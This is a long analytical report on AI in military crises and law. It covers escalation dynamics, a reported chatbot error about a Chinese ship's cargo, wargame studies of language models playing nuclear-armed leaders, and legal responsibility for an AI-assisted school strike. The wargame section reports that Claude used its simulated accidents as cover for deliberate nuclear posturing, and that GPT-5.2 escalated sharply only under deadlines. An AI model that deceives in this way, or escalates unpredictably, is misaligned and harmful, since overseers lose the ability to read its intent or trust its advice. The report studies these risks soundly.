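Speed can also leave less time for diplomacy and second thoughts. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy leaned towards an air strike at first and settled on a naval blockade after days of argument. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) puts the recorded discussions among his advisers at 43 hours. Software that can plan an air strike in an hour removes one practical reason for delay, though a president can still choose to wait. A rival who knows how fast the other side can act has to hurry too. A lawful strike can also anger a country whose support a peace settlement will need, as War on the Rocks points out. Judging that risk requires consulting diplomats and allies, which faster targeting software doesn't speed up.

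The two sides' systems can also react to each other. Suppose two rivals each put the chance that the other will attack at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. One puts its air defences on alert as a precaution. The other's software treats an alert or similar precaution as twice as likely before an attack as at other times, so its estimate rises to 18 per cent, and its commanders disperse their aircraft. The first side's software then does the same calculation for the dispersal. Once each side has seen the other take three precautions, both estimates are 47 per cent, although neither government planned to attack.

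The software erred by treating every alert as evidence of the rival's plans, when most were responses to its own side's last move. To correct for this, it would need a record of its own side's actions and an estimate of how the rival saw them. Human staffs make the same mistake, but usually more slowly, so someone may have time to call the other side.

Corrupted or planted data can cause escalation. Homeland Security News Wire warns that this may happen even when a state poisons an opponent's data only to fool a targeting system. The opponent's software combines the false data with its other data, so the state that planted it can't control the result. A third country that would benefit from a war between two others also has a motive to plant data. The same article predicts attacks on the data centres and undersea cables that these systems need. A government that loses its data feeds during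 a crisis may well interpret the outage as the start of an attack.

### When striking first looks better

Suppose a government must either strike first or wait. If it waits and the attack is real, it suffers a loss L. If it strikes and no attack was coming, it has started a needless war at a cost C. Count the other two outcomes as zero for the moment. If the probability of attack is p, waiting costs p × L on average and striking costs (1 − p) × C. Striking looks better when

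p > C / (C + L)

With C at 6 and L at 4, the threshold is 60 per cent. Two independent warning signs at the river bring the estimated chance of attack to 46 per cent, so the government waits. Then the neighbour acquires faster missiles, which could destroy most of the defenders' aircraft before they take off. This raises L to 9 and lowers the threshold to 40 per cent.

| Loss if the attack is real (L) | Average cost of waiting | Average cost of striking | Better choice |
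|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.46 × 4 = 1.84 | 0.54 × 6 = 3.24 | Wait |
| 9 | 0.46 × 9 = 4.14 | 0.54 × 6 = 3.24 | Strike |

The estimate is 46 per cent in both rows, and nobody has learned anything new about what the brigade intends. A government that followed the rule with a 40 per cent threshold would strike whenever it saw both signs, and more than half of those strikes would hit a brigade that was only on exercise.

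An error in the estimate matters more when the threshold is low. If the second sign only repeats the first, the true figure is 17 per cent, and striking would make sense only if L were above 28.5. With L at 4, the government would have waited at either figure.

The formula also sets the threshold for a first strike too low, because it counts no harm from striking a real attacker, even though that still means a war. If the harm from that war is 3, the threshold becomes C / (C + L − 3), which is 50 per cent when C is 6 and L is 9, so a probability of 46 per cent is no longer enough. C is also easy to underestimate. Against a nuclear-armed neighbour it might be 60 rather than 6, which would raise the original threshold to 87 per cent.

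Governments can also reduce L. If concrete aircraft shelters cut L from 9 to 3, the threshold rises to 67 per cent, so shelters might do more to prevent a mistaken war than a better prediction model would. The choice between striking and waiting is artificial, because a real government could also send reinforcements to the river or ask the neighbour what the brigade is doing.

### The Chinese ship

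CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published on 18 September, was the first to report that a chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship's cargo nearly led American forces to board the ship. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* and the AFP report in The Straits Times all repeat CNN's account, so all four count as a single report.

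CNN traced the raw intelligence about the ship's manifest to Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. Neither that command nor the Pentagon responded to CNN's questions. No official has confirmed or denied the account, and the intelligence report isn't public.

Accounts of CNN's report differ on some details. AFP notes that CNN didn't say where the ship was bound, but Homeland Security News Wire says the supposed components were going to Iran. AFP attributes the phrases "entirely false" and "almost started a war" to one source, and The Indian Express to two.

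Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have called for the inspectors general of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to investigate. Their letter mentions the danger of acting on AI errors against "a nuclear-armed adversary". The letter relies on public reports, so it adds political weight but no evidence. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, the senators' material doesn't independently establish what happened. An inspector general with access to the report and the chatbot's logs could settle the matter.

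Something like this probably happened, given four anonymous sources and no denial. It is much less certain that it almost started a war, because that claim rests on a judgement about how China would have reacted. In 1993 American intelligence agencies wrongly believed that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors eventually searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. So a false report about a Chinese cargo can arise without AI and doesn't always lead to war. But diplomats had weeks to arrange the *Yinhe* inspection, whereas in 2026 the aircraft had already taken off when somebody reread the intelligence.

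One of CNN's sources said similar AI errors have turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Officials also told CNN that analysts are under pressure to write reports faster, and that the government has no single standard for verifying the tools' output. Under its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon aims to give its three million staff access to AI models.

### Early wargames with language models

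Researchers can't stage a real crisis, so they simulate one with language models acting as the governments. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) simulated eight invented countries, all run by the same model. They tested five models over 14 turns, starting from a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five escalated in some form, often in ways that were hard to predict, and several entered arms races. In rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The most violent model was GPT-4-Base, which hadn't had the usual training to make it safe and helpful and is therefore an unrealistic choice of adviser for a government.

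The study had no human players, so it couldn't show whether people would have been calmer. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared people with models. In it, 214 national security experts, playing in teams, responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models simulated the same teams. The paper found considerable overall agreement between the two, though the models could be more aggressive on particular actions and changed their choices a good deal when the scenario changed. Payne's summary, that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, is stronger than these findings. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices, which is a serious flaw in a tool for judging how a particular leader will act.

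Some of the models' aggression may be easy to remove. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models (2025)* makes two simple, non-technical changes to the design of an earlier wargame and reports much less escalation throughout. If so, the early results depended as much on how researchers set up the models as on the models themselves, and an armed force could undo the improvement by setting them up differently, perhaps without noticing.

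### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, ran a longer and more elaborate experiment in 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers loosely based on the Cold War. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention, and chose an action that could differ from it. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

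At least one side made nuclear threats or gestures in every game. Many games went further:

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use or worse | Games with a threat of strategic nuclear strikes or worse | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages come from few games. Each model appeared 14 times, counting a game against itself as two appearances, so 7 per cent is one appearance. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the accident rule raised its choice to the top of the scale. It had picked a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but his main text is clear that it didn't. Gemini did choose all-out war, on the fourth turn of a crisis about fear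 of a first strike.

The most useful finding is that GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons more often in games with a deadline. In games with no explicit deadline, it used them in one of six appearances and lost every game against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it used them in all eight appearances and won 75 per cent. If the appearances were independent, a gap that wide would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. They weren't fully independent, though, and because the deadline games also had different stories, Payne can't completely separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the plot. Even so, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have thought it far more cautious than it was.

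The other models also failed to predict this. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. It treated GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve and forecast a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened strategic nuclear strikes and won. Claude's forecasts had been the most accurate of the three models' in open-ended play. Past behaviour was a good guide until the opponent had something to lose by waiting, which is also when a real military staff would most need the forecast.

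Threats rarely led opponents to de-escalate. Opponents did so 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear-level action, and 18 per cent of the time after the actual use of tactical nuclear weapons or worse. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender. No model chose any of them during the tournament, even when it was losing.

Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. The opponent saw only the action, so it could not tell an accident from a deliberate choice. In its private reasoning, Claude sometimes treated its own accident as cover for deliberate nuclear posturing, so an opponent that assumed the action was accidental could also have been wrong.

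### From simulated leaders to real advisers

These results don't measure what happens when a language model advises a staff. In Payne's games, the models played leaders whom no one could overrule, and the rules let a side win through nuclear strikes. A player who was losing on the last turn had nothing more to lose, but a real leader who fired nuclear weapons on the last day of a crisis would still have to live with the other side's retaliation.

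The prompts also influenced the play. Payne told the models that one of the two leaders was unpredictable, so Gemini's remarks about using unpredictability as a tool partly repeat what it was told. His games had no human players under the same rules, so we can't conclude from the 86 per cent figure for Claude that it was more reckless than human generals would have been.

Comparisons made under the same rules are more informative. GPT-5.2 behaved differently under a deadline, which is a good reason to test any military model with and without time pressure. The unused concessions are also a reason to look at which options a model leaves out. If a general asks for three options and the model never drafts one with a concession, the general may never consider making one. The people in charge can check for this by counting how often concessions appear in the model's drafts.

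To learn how a model's advice affects decisions, researchers would have to give the same crisis to human staffs with and without a model and compare what they decided. Some of the advice would have to be good and some bad, so that the researchers could detect both automation bias and algorithm aversion. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark (2026)* extends the testing of models to proliferation and arms control, which is welcome because much of the work of avoiding nuclear war happens before any crisis. But it still evaluates the models themselves rather than the decisions of human staffs who use them.

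### The case that AI makes crises safer

Wars also start because people misread one another, and software might help reduce those misreadings. It can monitor every road at once, match a neighbour's exercise to the same one held last May, and detect that the field hospitals an invasion would need are missing. If it does the routine analysis in ten minutes rather than six hours, leaders have nearly six more hours to think and make phone calls. The danger is that commanders will use that time to move earlier instead.

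A Chinese experiment offers some evidence that AI could reduce the misreadings that lead to escalation. Marine Insight reports that researchers led by Sun Shengzhi, of the China Coast Guard Academy, built a system to help coastguard commanders judge whether another vessel is passing through, fishing or deliberately harassing them. In simulations it identified the intention correctly 89.6 per cent of the time, against 68.5 per cent for the existing rule-based system, so it made about two-thirds fewer misreadings. The risk that the simulated coastguard ship would use lethal weapons fell from 0.3 per cent to zero.

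The improvement in reading intentions is more convincing than the drop in lethal incidents from 0.3 per cent to zero, which means little without the number of runs. A system with the old risk would show no lethal incidents about 41 per cent of the time in 300 runs, and about 5 per cent of the time in 1,000. The simulated vessels also had programmed intentions, while a real captain may be fishing and spying on the same trip.

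Better warning can lead to more mistaken strikes. In the river example, suppose improved software cuts how often each sign appears in an exercise from 20 to 10 per cent. Exercises that show both signs fall from 38 to about 10 in 1,000 mobilisations, and the chance of attack when both signs appear is now 77 per cent. A government with a 40 per cent threshold makes far fewer mistaken strikes. But a government with a 60 per cent threshold, which used to wait every time, will now strike when it sees both signs, and will be wrong about 10 times in 1,000 mobilisations. That government may still be better off overall, because it also stops 32 real attacks, but a neighbour struck during an exercise is worse off.

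War on the Rocks proposes that targeting software should also remind commanders of precedents and of subjects sensitive to allies. This seems a good use of a language model, because an irrelevant reminder wastes only a minute. Before anyone launched an aircraft towards the Chinese ship, a similar tool could have prompted commanders to check which evidence about the cargo came from a person and which from a chatbot.

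### Human control of nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, with no inspections or penalty for breaking it, and neither country could easily verify how the other's command system works. It was still worth having, because neither side gives up anything it should want to keep, and diplomats gain a common position to build on.

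The earlier American commitment was broader. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out. The word "informing" is important because a president may have only minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles. If software has classified the launch, estimated its target and ranked the replies, the president could remain in full control of the decision while knowing almost nothing except what the software produced. Petrov helped because he doubted the warning itself, several levels below anyone who could have ordered a launch.

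A framework issued with National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's main directive on AI and security, repeated the broader commitment in October 2024. The Trump administration has since revoked the memorandum, a decision the three senators criticise in their letter. The revocation may have removed a written limit on how far software can shape the information that reaches the president, though it doesn't give a machine control of nuclear weapons.

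Neither version covers conventional strikes that threaten nuclear weapons. China's DF-26 missile, for example, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. If the launcher in the barn belonged to a country with such missiles, targeting software could label it correctly and an officer could properly approve a conventional strike, yet that country might conclude that an attack on its nuclear forces had begun.

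## Legal responsibility for an AI-assisted strike

If armed forces bomb the wrong building, their state may have broken the law even if nobody committed a crime. As Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) explains, every war crime violates the laws of war, but many violations aren't war crimes. A state must make amends for any violation, but to imprison someone for a war crime, prosecutors have to prove what that person knew or intended. Software that recommends targets makes this harder to prove, because everyone who relied on it can blame the mistake on its recommendation.

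### Which rules bind the United States

The most detailed targeting rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. The United States has ratified the Conventions, which mainly protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in enemy hands. It signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Iran hasn't ratified it either, so the Protocol doesn't bind either country as a treaty.

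Customary law, the rules that states follow because they consider them legally binding, applies even to states that never joined a treaty containing the same rules. The United States accepts distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as binding, though it disputes some of the Protocol's details. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes the customary duty to take precautions in much the same words as the Protocol.

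Under the Protocol, if there is doubt about an object that normally serves civilians, such as a school, attackers must presume that it is civilian. The University of Western Australia's *Six months into the US‑Iran war, will there be any accountability* applies this rule to the war. The Pentagon used to deny in its law of war manual that customary international law contained such a presumption, but in July 2023 it revised the manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. This helps less at Minab than it might seem to, because the target database wrongly identified the building as military.

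American prosecutors can use the War Crimes Act of 1996, but it covers only listed offences, including grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions and of any protocol that the United States has joined. It does not cover the grave breaches added by Protocol I, which the United States has not joined.

### What Article 57 requires

Article 57 of the Protocol sets out the precautions an attacker must take. Each of them raises a question about Minab:

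| Duty under Article 57 | Question about the school |
|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is military | Did anyone compare the database entry with recent images? |
| Choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm | Could the missiles have arrived at night? |
| Don't attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive | Whom did staff expect to find in the building? |
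| Cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be military | Did anyone look at the site that morning? |
| Warn civilians, unless circumstances don't permit it | Would a warning have given away the opening attack? |

The verification duty comes first in practice. Staff who mistake a school for a naval building will also underestimate how many children are inside, so their proportionality assessment will be wrong too.

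Many states read "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Courts judge commanders on the information they had at the time. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after a German general accused of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. An American tribunal acquitted him of that charge in 1948 because he had honestly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. But the rule doesn't protect a commander who avoids finding things out, because courts also consider what a reasonable check would have turned up.

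How much checking is reasonable depends on the target. Staff have little time to check a launcher that may leave in half an hour. But the school had stood in the same place for years, and the United States chose when to start the war. Its lawyers could defend the rush as necessary for a surprise attack on 1,000 targets, but that defense covers only targets that could escape or shoot back. Commanders could have left a doubtful building until the second day.

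Better software may also make the duty stricter. If an analyst takes a day to compare old and new images of one site, checking 1,000 sites takes 1,000 working days, which a commander could fairly call impossible. A program that takes a minute per site would finish in less than 17 hours. An army that owns such a program and doesn't run it will struggle to argue that the check wasn't feasible, though an army without one could still argue this.

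Amnesty International concluded in March that American forces had failed to take feasible precautions, as Common Dreams (2026) reports. A response in Just Security to a critical open letter argued more cautiously that whether a mistake in war breaks the law depends on whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, and that this required more investigation. This is the right test, but reporters' later findings make the mistake look less reasonable. An analyst had recorded the changes at the site in 2019, and senior officers reportedly received warnings that target data were years old. If those reports are accurate, the United States very probably broke the duty to verify.

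The introduction to *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (Boothby, 2026) raises the question of why Iran would put a school beside a military facility. Defenders have a duty to keep civilians away from military targets where feasible, but Iran's failure to do so wouldn't have released the attackers from their own duty to check the target.

### Analysts and approving commanders

Article 57 binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack". This phrase clearly includes the officer who approves a strike, and probably the staff who prepare the coordinates. It is hard to read it as including somebody who neglected a database entry years earlier, when nobody was planning an attack on that site.

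According to Human Rights Watch, a serious violation of Article 57 becomes a war crime if a person commits it deliberately or recklessly, so not every violation is a crime. Recklessness means knowingly taking a substantial risk, while negligence means missing a risk that a careful person would have noticed. A captain who suspects that a barn now houses refugees and approves the strike anyway may be reckless, but one who never considers the possibility is at most negligent, even if the strike kills them.

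The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects, and its general rule requires intent and knowledge. A commander who sincerely believes a school is a barracks has a strong defence under that wording, however careless the mistake.

A machine's recommendation can help the prosecution or the defense. A score of 0.95 gives an officer grounds to say that their belief about the target was sincere. If the machine also warned that the entry was seven years old, the officer would find it harder to deny knowing of the risk. At Minab, much would depend on what the reported warnings covered. An officer who dismissed a warning about this particular building would be in much more legal trouble than one who dismissed hundreds of identical alerts together.

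Responsibility is also harder to assign when a commander approves a long list of targets. Suppose each of 1,000 nominated buildings has an independent 1 per cent chance of being civilian. An officer who approves one of them takes a 1 per cent risk, which a court might not call substantial. A general who approves the whole list can be more than 99.99 per cent sure that it contains at least one civilian building. But criminal trials usually concern a particular attack, so the general may be able to argue that the risk was only 1 per cent each time.

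Knowledge of a building and the decision to strike it can also belong to different people. The analyst who recorded the changes in 2019 knew about the building but didn't order the strike, and the commander who approved it may not have known about the analyst's note. A court can't convict either of them by combining one person's knowledge with the other's decision.

Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, argues that Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice is a more realistic basis for holding individuals to account than the Rome Statute. According to a passage from his article that Lawyers, Guns & Money (2026) quotes, a prosecutor would only need to show that somebody culpably neglected a legal duty, not that they meant to hit a school. The maximum sentence for neglect that causes a death has been 18 months' confinement, far below that for a war crime. The Code mainly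 covers people in uniform, so a court-martial would probably have no jurisdiction if the person who failed to update the entry was a civilian at the Defense Intelligence Agency.

Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, says in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas) that investigators would likely ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including the output of any AI system. He adds that the commander, or the commander's advisers, must know where the intelligence comes from. An officer who says the system recommended the strike would therefore still have to explain what they knew about how the system worked and what it had checked.

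### Superiors

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors can be guilty of crimes they didn't order. The Rome Statute holds a commander responsible for a crime committed by subordinates under his or her effective control if the commander knew or should have known about it and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it.

Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, so it may not cover a general who lets a careless targeting cell carry on, though it seems made for such a case. If every analyst and officer below the general was only negligent, there may be no war crime for the general to answer for. The software's errors don't count as one either, because in law a program isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime. A general who knows that Maven mislabels buildings and does nothing therefore doesn't meet the conditions for command responsibility, even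 if a general who knew that a platoon was murdering people and did nothing would.

The general can still be liable, because superiors are legally responsible for their own orders and their own neglect of duty. If commanders overrode warnings to save time, as CNN's sources said, the case against them would concern their own decision.

The people who set the policy are harder to hold legally responsible. Lawfare argues that investigators should consider whether Hegseth's dismantling of the military's civilian-protection structure helped make the attack possible. Cutting a team from ten people to one may be reckless in the everyday sense, but a prosecutor would have to connect the cut to this strike and show that Hegseth was aware of a substantial risk of such strikes. Even without the cut, the team might have missed the school.

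### The UN mission's finding

On 17 September 2026, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a group of independent experts that the Human Rights Council created in 2022, reported that the strike on the school was a war crime. According to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), the report isn't binding but could become evidence in international courts. Paragraph 126, quoted in Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), finds "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States launched an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal conviction requires.

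The mission found that the school was the intended point of impact, so a stray missile or damage from the base next door couldn't explain the deaths. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission also found the school clearly identifiable as civilian and saw no evidence of military use. The mission concluded that American forces hadn't adequately verified the target. It considered this more than negligence because they knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes its conclusion that the United States acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness".

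The Straits Times also reports that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This new detail is hard to reconcile with earlier accounts, in which the target was a factory, an arms depot or a mislabelled part of the base. If it is true, the old label wasn't the only error, because somebody would have had current intelligence about a person and should have asked what kind of building that person was in.

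The Indian Express' *A UN mission says the US likely committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) adds that the mission took into account the American government's "deprioritisation" of civilian-harm mitigation, including public statements by the president and the defense secretary. Such statements are evidence about the climate in which officers worked, but they provide little evidence of what any officer knew about this building.

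Some lawyers accept that the strike was unlawful but criticise the mission's reasoning. The second Opinio Juris article treats it as beyond doubt that the United States and Israel committed war crimes in the conflict, but finds the mission's analysis unconvincing. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case. But the report, which is 18 pages long according to Hindustan Times, had a lot to cover, including another American strike and Iran's killing of protesters.

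The mission's reasoning has two weaknesses. First, it called the attack indiscriminate even though it found that American forces aimed precisely at the building. The law allows this, because an attack that isn't directed at a specific military objective is indiscriminate however accurate the missile. But the attackers will say that they directed it at what they believed was a military objective. Second, the Rome Statute has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack, and the version in Protocol I requires the attacker to know that the civilian losses will be excessive. The mission's wording closely follows a broader offence in the Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law, a study the United States has criticised in other respects.

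The evidence of recklessness is also thin. A failure to verify is consistent with negligence, while recklessness requires proof that a person saw the risk. The mission acknowledges in paragraph 126 that it had no answers or internal findings from the United States. An official record of the warnings that CNN's sources described would strengthen the case far more than another satellite image of the playground. The finding also concerns "the United States", whereas a criminal conviction would require an individual defendant and proof of that person's state of mind.

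The White House replied that the Human Rights Council had spent decades "spouting unserious nonsense". According to Voice of America's Ukrainian service (2026), White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. A State Department official said the government gave the findings no credence and noted that it had left the Council. The mission said the American government did not answer its June requests for information and meetings. None of the American replies addresses how the school was approved as a target.

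No court is likely to take the matter up soon. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over the war, but that could also expose Iranian officials to prosecution, since the same UN report accuses them of crimes against humanity.

### Kunduz and Kabul

American forces have made similar mistakes without such systems, and the penalties were light.

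On 3 October 2015, an American gunship killed 42 people when it fired on a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The crew had been sent to hit a nearby building that the Taliban had seized, but the aircraft's targeting system pointed them to an empty field, so they looked for a building that matched a verbal description and chose the hospital. Later in the flight the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew continued to rely on the description. They radioed the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters just before firing. The headquarters had those coordinates on a no-strike list, but nobody noticed the match.

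The military's investigation found that some personnel had violated the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It concluded that the strike wasn't a war crime because they hadn't meant to hit a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative penalties, such as reprimands or removal from command, but nobody faced criminal charges.

On 29 August 2021, drone operators watched Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker in Kabul, for about eight hours and mistook him for an Islamic State bomber. The strike killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general found that a child was visible in the footage two minutes before the launch. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

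Here is how these cases compare with the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade:

| Strike | Killed | What went wrong | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1999 | 3 | The CIA misidentified the building | One CIA officer dismissed, six reprimanded |
| Kunduz, 2015 | 42 | The crew attacked the wrong building | 16 administrative penalties |
| Kabul, 2021 | 10 | Operators misread a man's movements | None |

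The United States rarely treats an unintended strike as a crime, so if nobody goes to prison for Minab, AI won't be the obvious reason. After the Kunduz strike, though, investigators could at least ask the crew why they had chosen that building. When a model identifies the target, there may be nobody who can explain the choice, and investigators will then depend on whatever records the system kept.

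### The state

Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz’s Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* points out that the United States is responsible for violations by its armed forces. The Hague Convention of 1907, which the United States ratified, makes a state responsible for all acts of people in its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations.

Holding the state responsible avoids most of the problems with prosecuting individuals. It doesn't matter whether the mistake came from an analyst, a general or a piece of software, since the state employed the people and used the software. Nobody has to find one person who knew everything. Human Rights Watch says that full reparation includes compensation and rehabilitation, and that states must also investigate and prosecute where appropriate.

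A state isn't automatically responsible for a mistaken strike. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires feasible precautions, but it doesn't require the result to be correct. Suppose an army checks a building with fresh imagery, a second source and a well-tested model before striking it, and all three are wrong because the enemy planted false evidence. The state may have broken no rule, in which case it would owe nothing to the families of those killed.

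Compensation is also hard to obtain when a state did break the rules. The law that lets people sue the American government for negligence excludes claims over combat and claims over injuries abroad. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent, and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s. It also ended a 1955 treaty with Iran that had let the court hear some cases.

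Governments sometimes compensate victims' families without admitting liability, as the United States did after the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed, with $300,000 for each victim who had been earning a wage and $150,000 for each who hadn't.

### The developer

In principle, people injured by a defective product can sue its maker. They might argue that a safer design was available or that the company failed to warn users about a known weakness. The second argument would fit the Minab strike better. If Palantir knew that staff expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence and that it couldn't, a warning might have saved the school. There is no public evidence that Palantir knew this, and the company says that finding such faults isn't its job.

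The families would face serious obstacles even with that evidence. After the Vincennes shootdown, victims' relatives sued the American government and companies that built parts of the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both claims. It reasoned that in combat the government owes no duty of reasonable care to the people it directs force against, even if they turn out to be civilians, and that lawsuits against the contractors would undermine this rule. A lawsuit over Maven would closely resemble this case, since Aegis also gave its crew information that they acted on.

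*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) gives contractors a further defence. The Supreme Court held that a contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. This test suits a fixed design, such as a helicopter door, better than software that changes every few weeks, because the Pentagon may have approved a function such as "rank targets" without approving how a particular version does it. Courts have disagreed about how far contractors are protected when the company, not the military, made the mistake.

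Causation would also be hard to prove. Palantir would argue that the database was wrong, that its customer maintained the data and that several people approved the target. The logs needed to test these claims would probably be secret.

Criminal charges are even less likely. An accomplice generally has to know they are helping someone commit a crime, and selling software that sometimes makes mistakes falls well short of that. The International Criminal Court can try only individuals, not companies.

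### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that learning machines cause harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias argued this in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He wrote that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine knows how it works, and the operator decides how to use it. But a learning machine changes its own rules during use, so the manufacturer can't predict what it will do and the operator can't fully control it. If it then causes harm, neither meets the conditions for blame.

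In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow considers an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers can say that they built a machine to make its own choices and warned the army that some would be bad. Sparrow argues that punishing the commanding officer would be unfair, because the officer didn't choose the target, and that punishing the machine would make no sense. He concludes that it is wrong to use such weapons, because fighting a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for each death.

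The argument about control is hard to apply to decision support. Unlike Sparrow's commander, the officer who approves a strike on the barn chooses the target and can refuse.

The argument about knowledge applies better here. The captain may never see the fact that would have changed the decision, as with the discarded report of children near the barn. We don't usually blame people for acting on false information they had no way to check. Davidovic makes a similar point about AI agents, but she asks whether the approval counts as human judgement at all, whereas Matthias asks whether the person deserves blame.

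A good reply is that commanders can be blamed for choosing to rely on the tool. A driver who skipped a brake inspection is at fault when the brakes fail, even though he couldn't have stopped in time. Likewise, a commander who adopts software without finding out how often it errs is responsible for the mistakes that follow. The Pentagon takes this position in general terms. An official told Lyngaas that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully rests "with the human operator and the chain of command, not within the software itself".

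This applies to whoever chose to rely on the system. A captain who is ordered to use Maven and has four minutes per target didn't make that choice. The people who bought the system, set the pace and decided how much testing was enough did. They had both knowledge and control when they made those decisions, so they can be blamed if the decisions were bad. A gap in responsibility remains only if everyone was careful and the system failed in a way nobody could have foreseen. That can happen, as it can with a human informant, but it isn't what the reporting on Minab describes.

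### Blame that lands in the wrong place

The more practical worry is that many people share the responsibility, but none of them has enough of it to be punished. At Minab, the database staff, the planners, the commanders who reportedly went ahead despite the warnings, and the officials who cut the civilian-harm team may each have contributed. Each can blame the others, and now also the software.

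In other cases, Madeleine Clare Elish argues, the human nearest to an automated system can end up absorbing the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She calls this a moral crumple zone, in a 2019 article of that name, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system signalled a valve to close, and operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, when it was stuck open. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, although the panel had misled them.

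An officer who approves targets from a list could easily become a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures elsewhere in the system, because their name is on the approval and no one's name is attached to the threshold, the training data or the missing database link. The Pentagon's statement about the human operator could encourage this if investigators look no further than the operator, but it also mentions the chain of command, which includes the operator's superiors.

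The record so far suggests that diffusion of responsibility is the bigger problem in the American armed forces. Nobody was punished for Kabul, and the penalties for Kunduz were spread over 16 people. The dismissal of a single CIA officer after Belgrade looks more like a crumple zone. An army could reduce both problems by naming in advance who is responsible for each part of the system, including who must keep an entry current and who decides whether a model is accurate enough. It would then be harder to blame a junior officer for a superior's decision.

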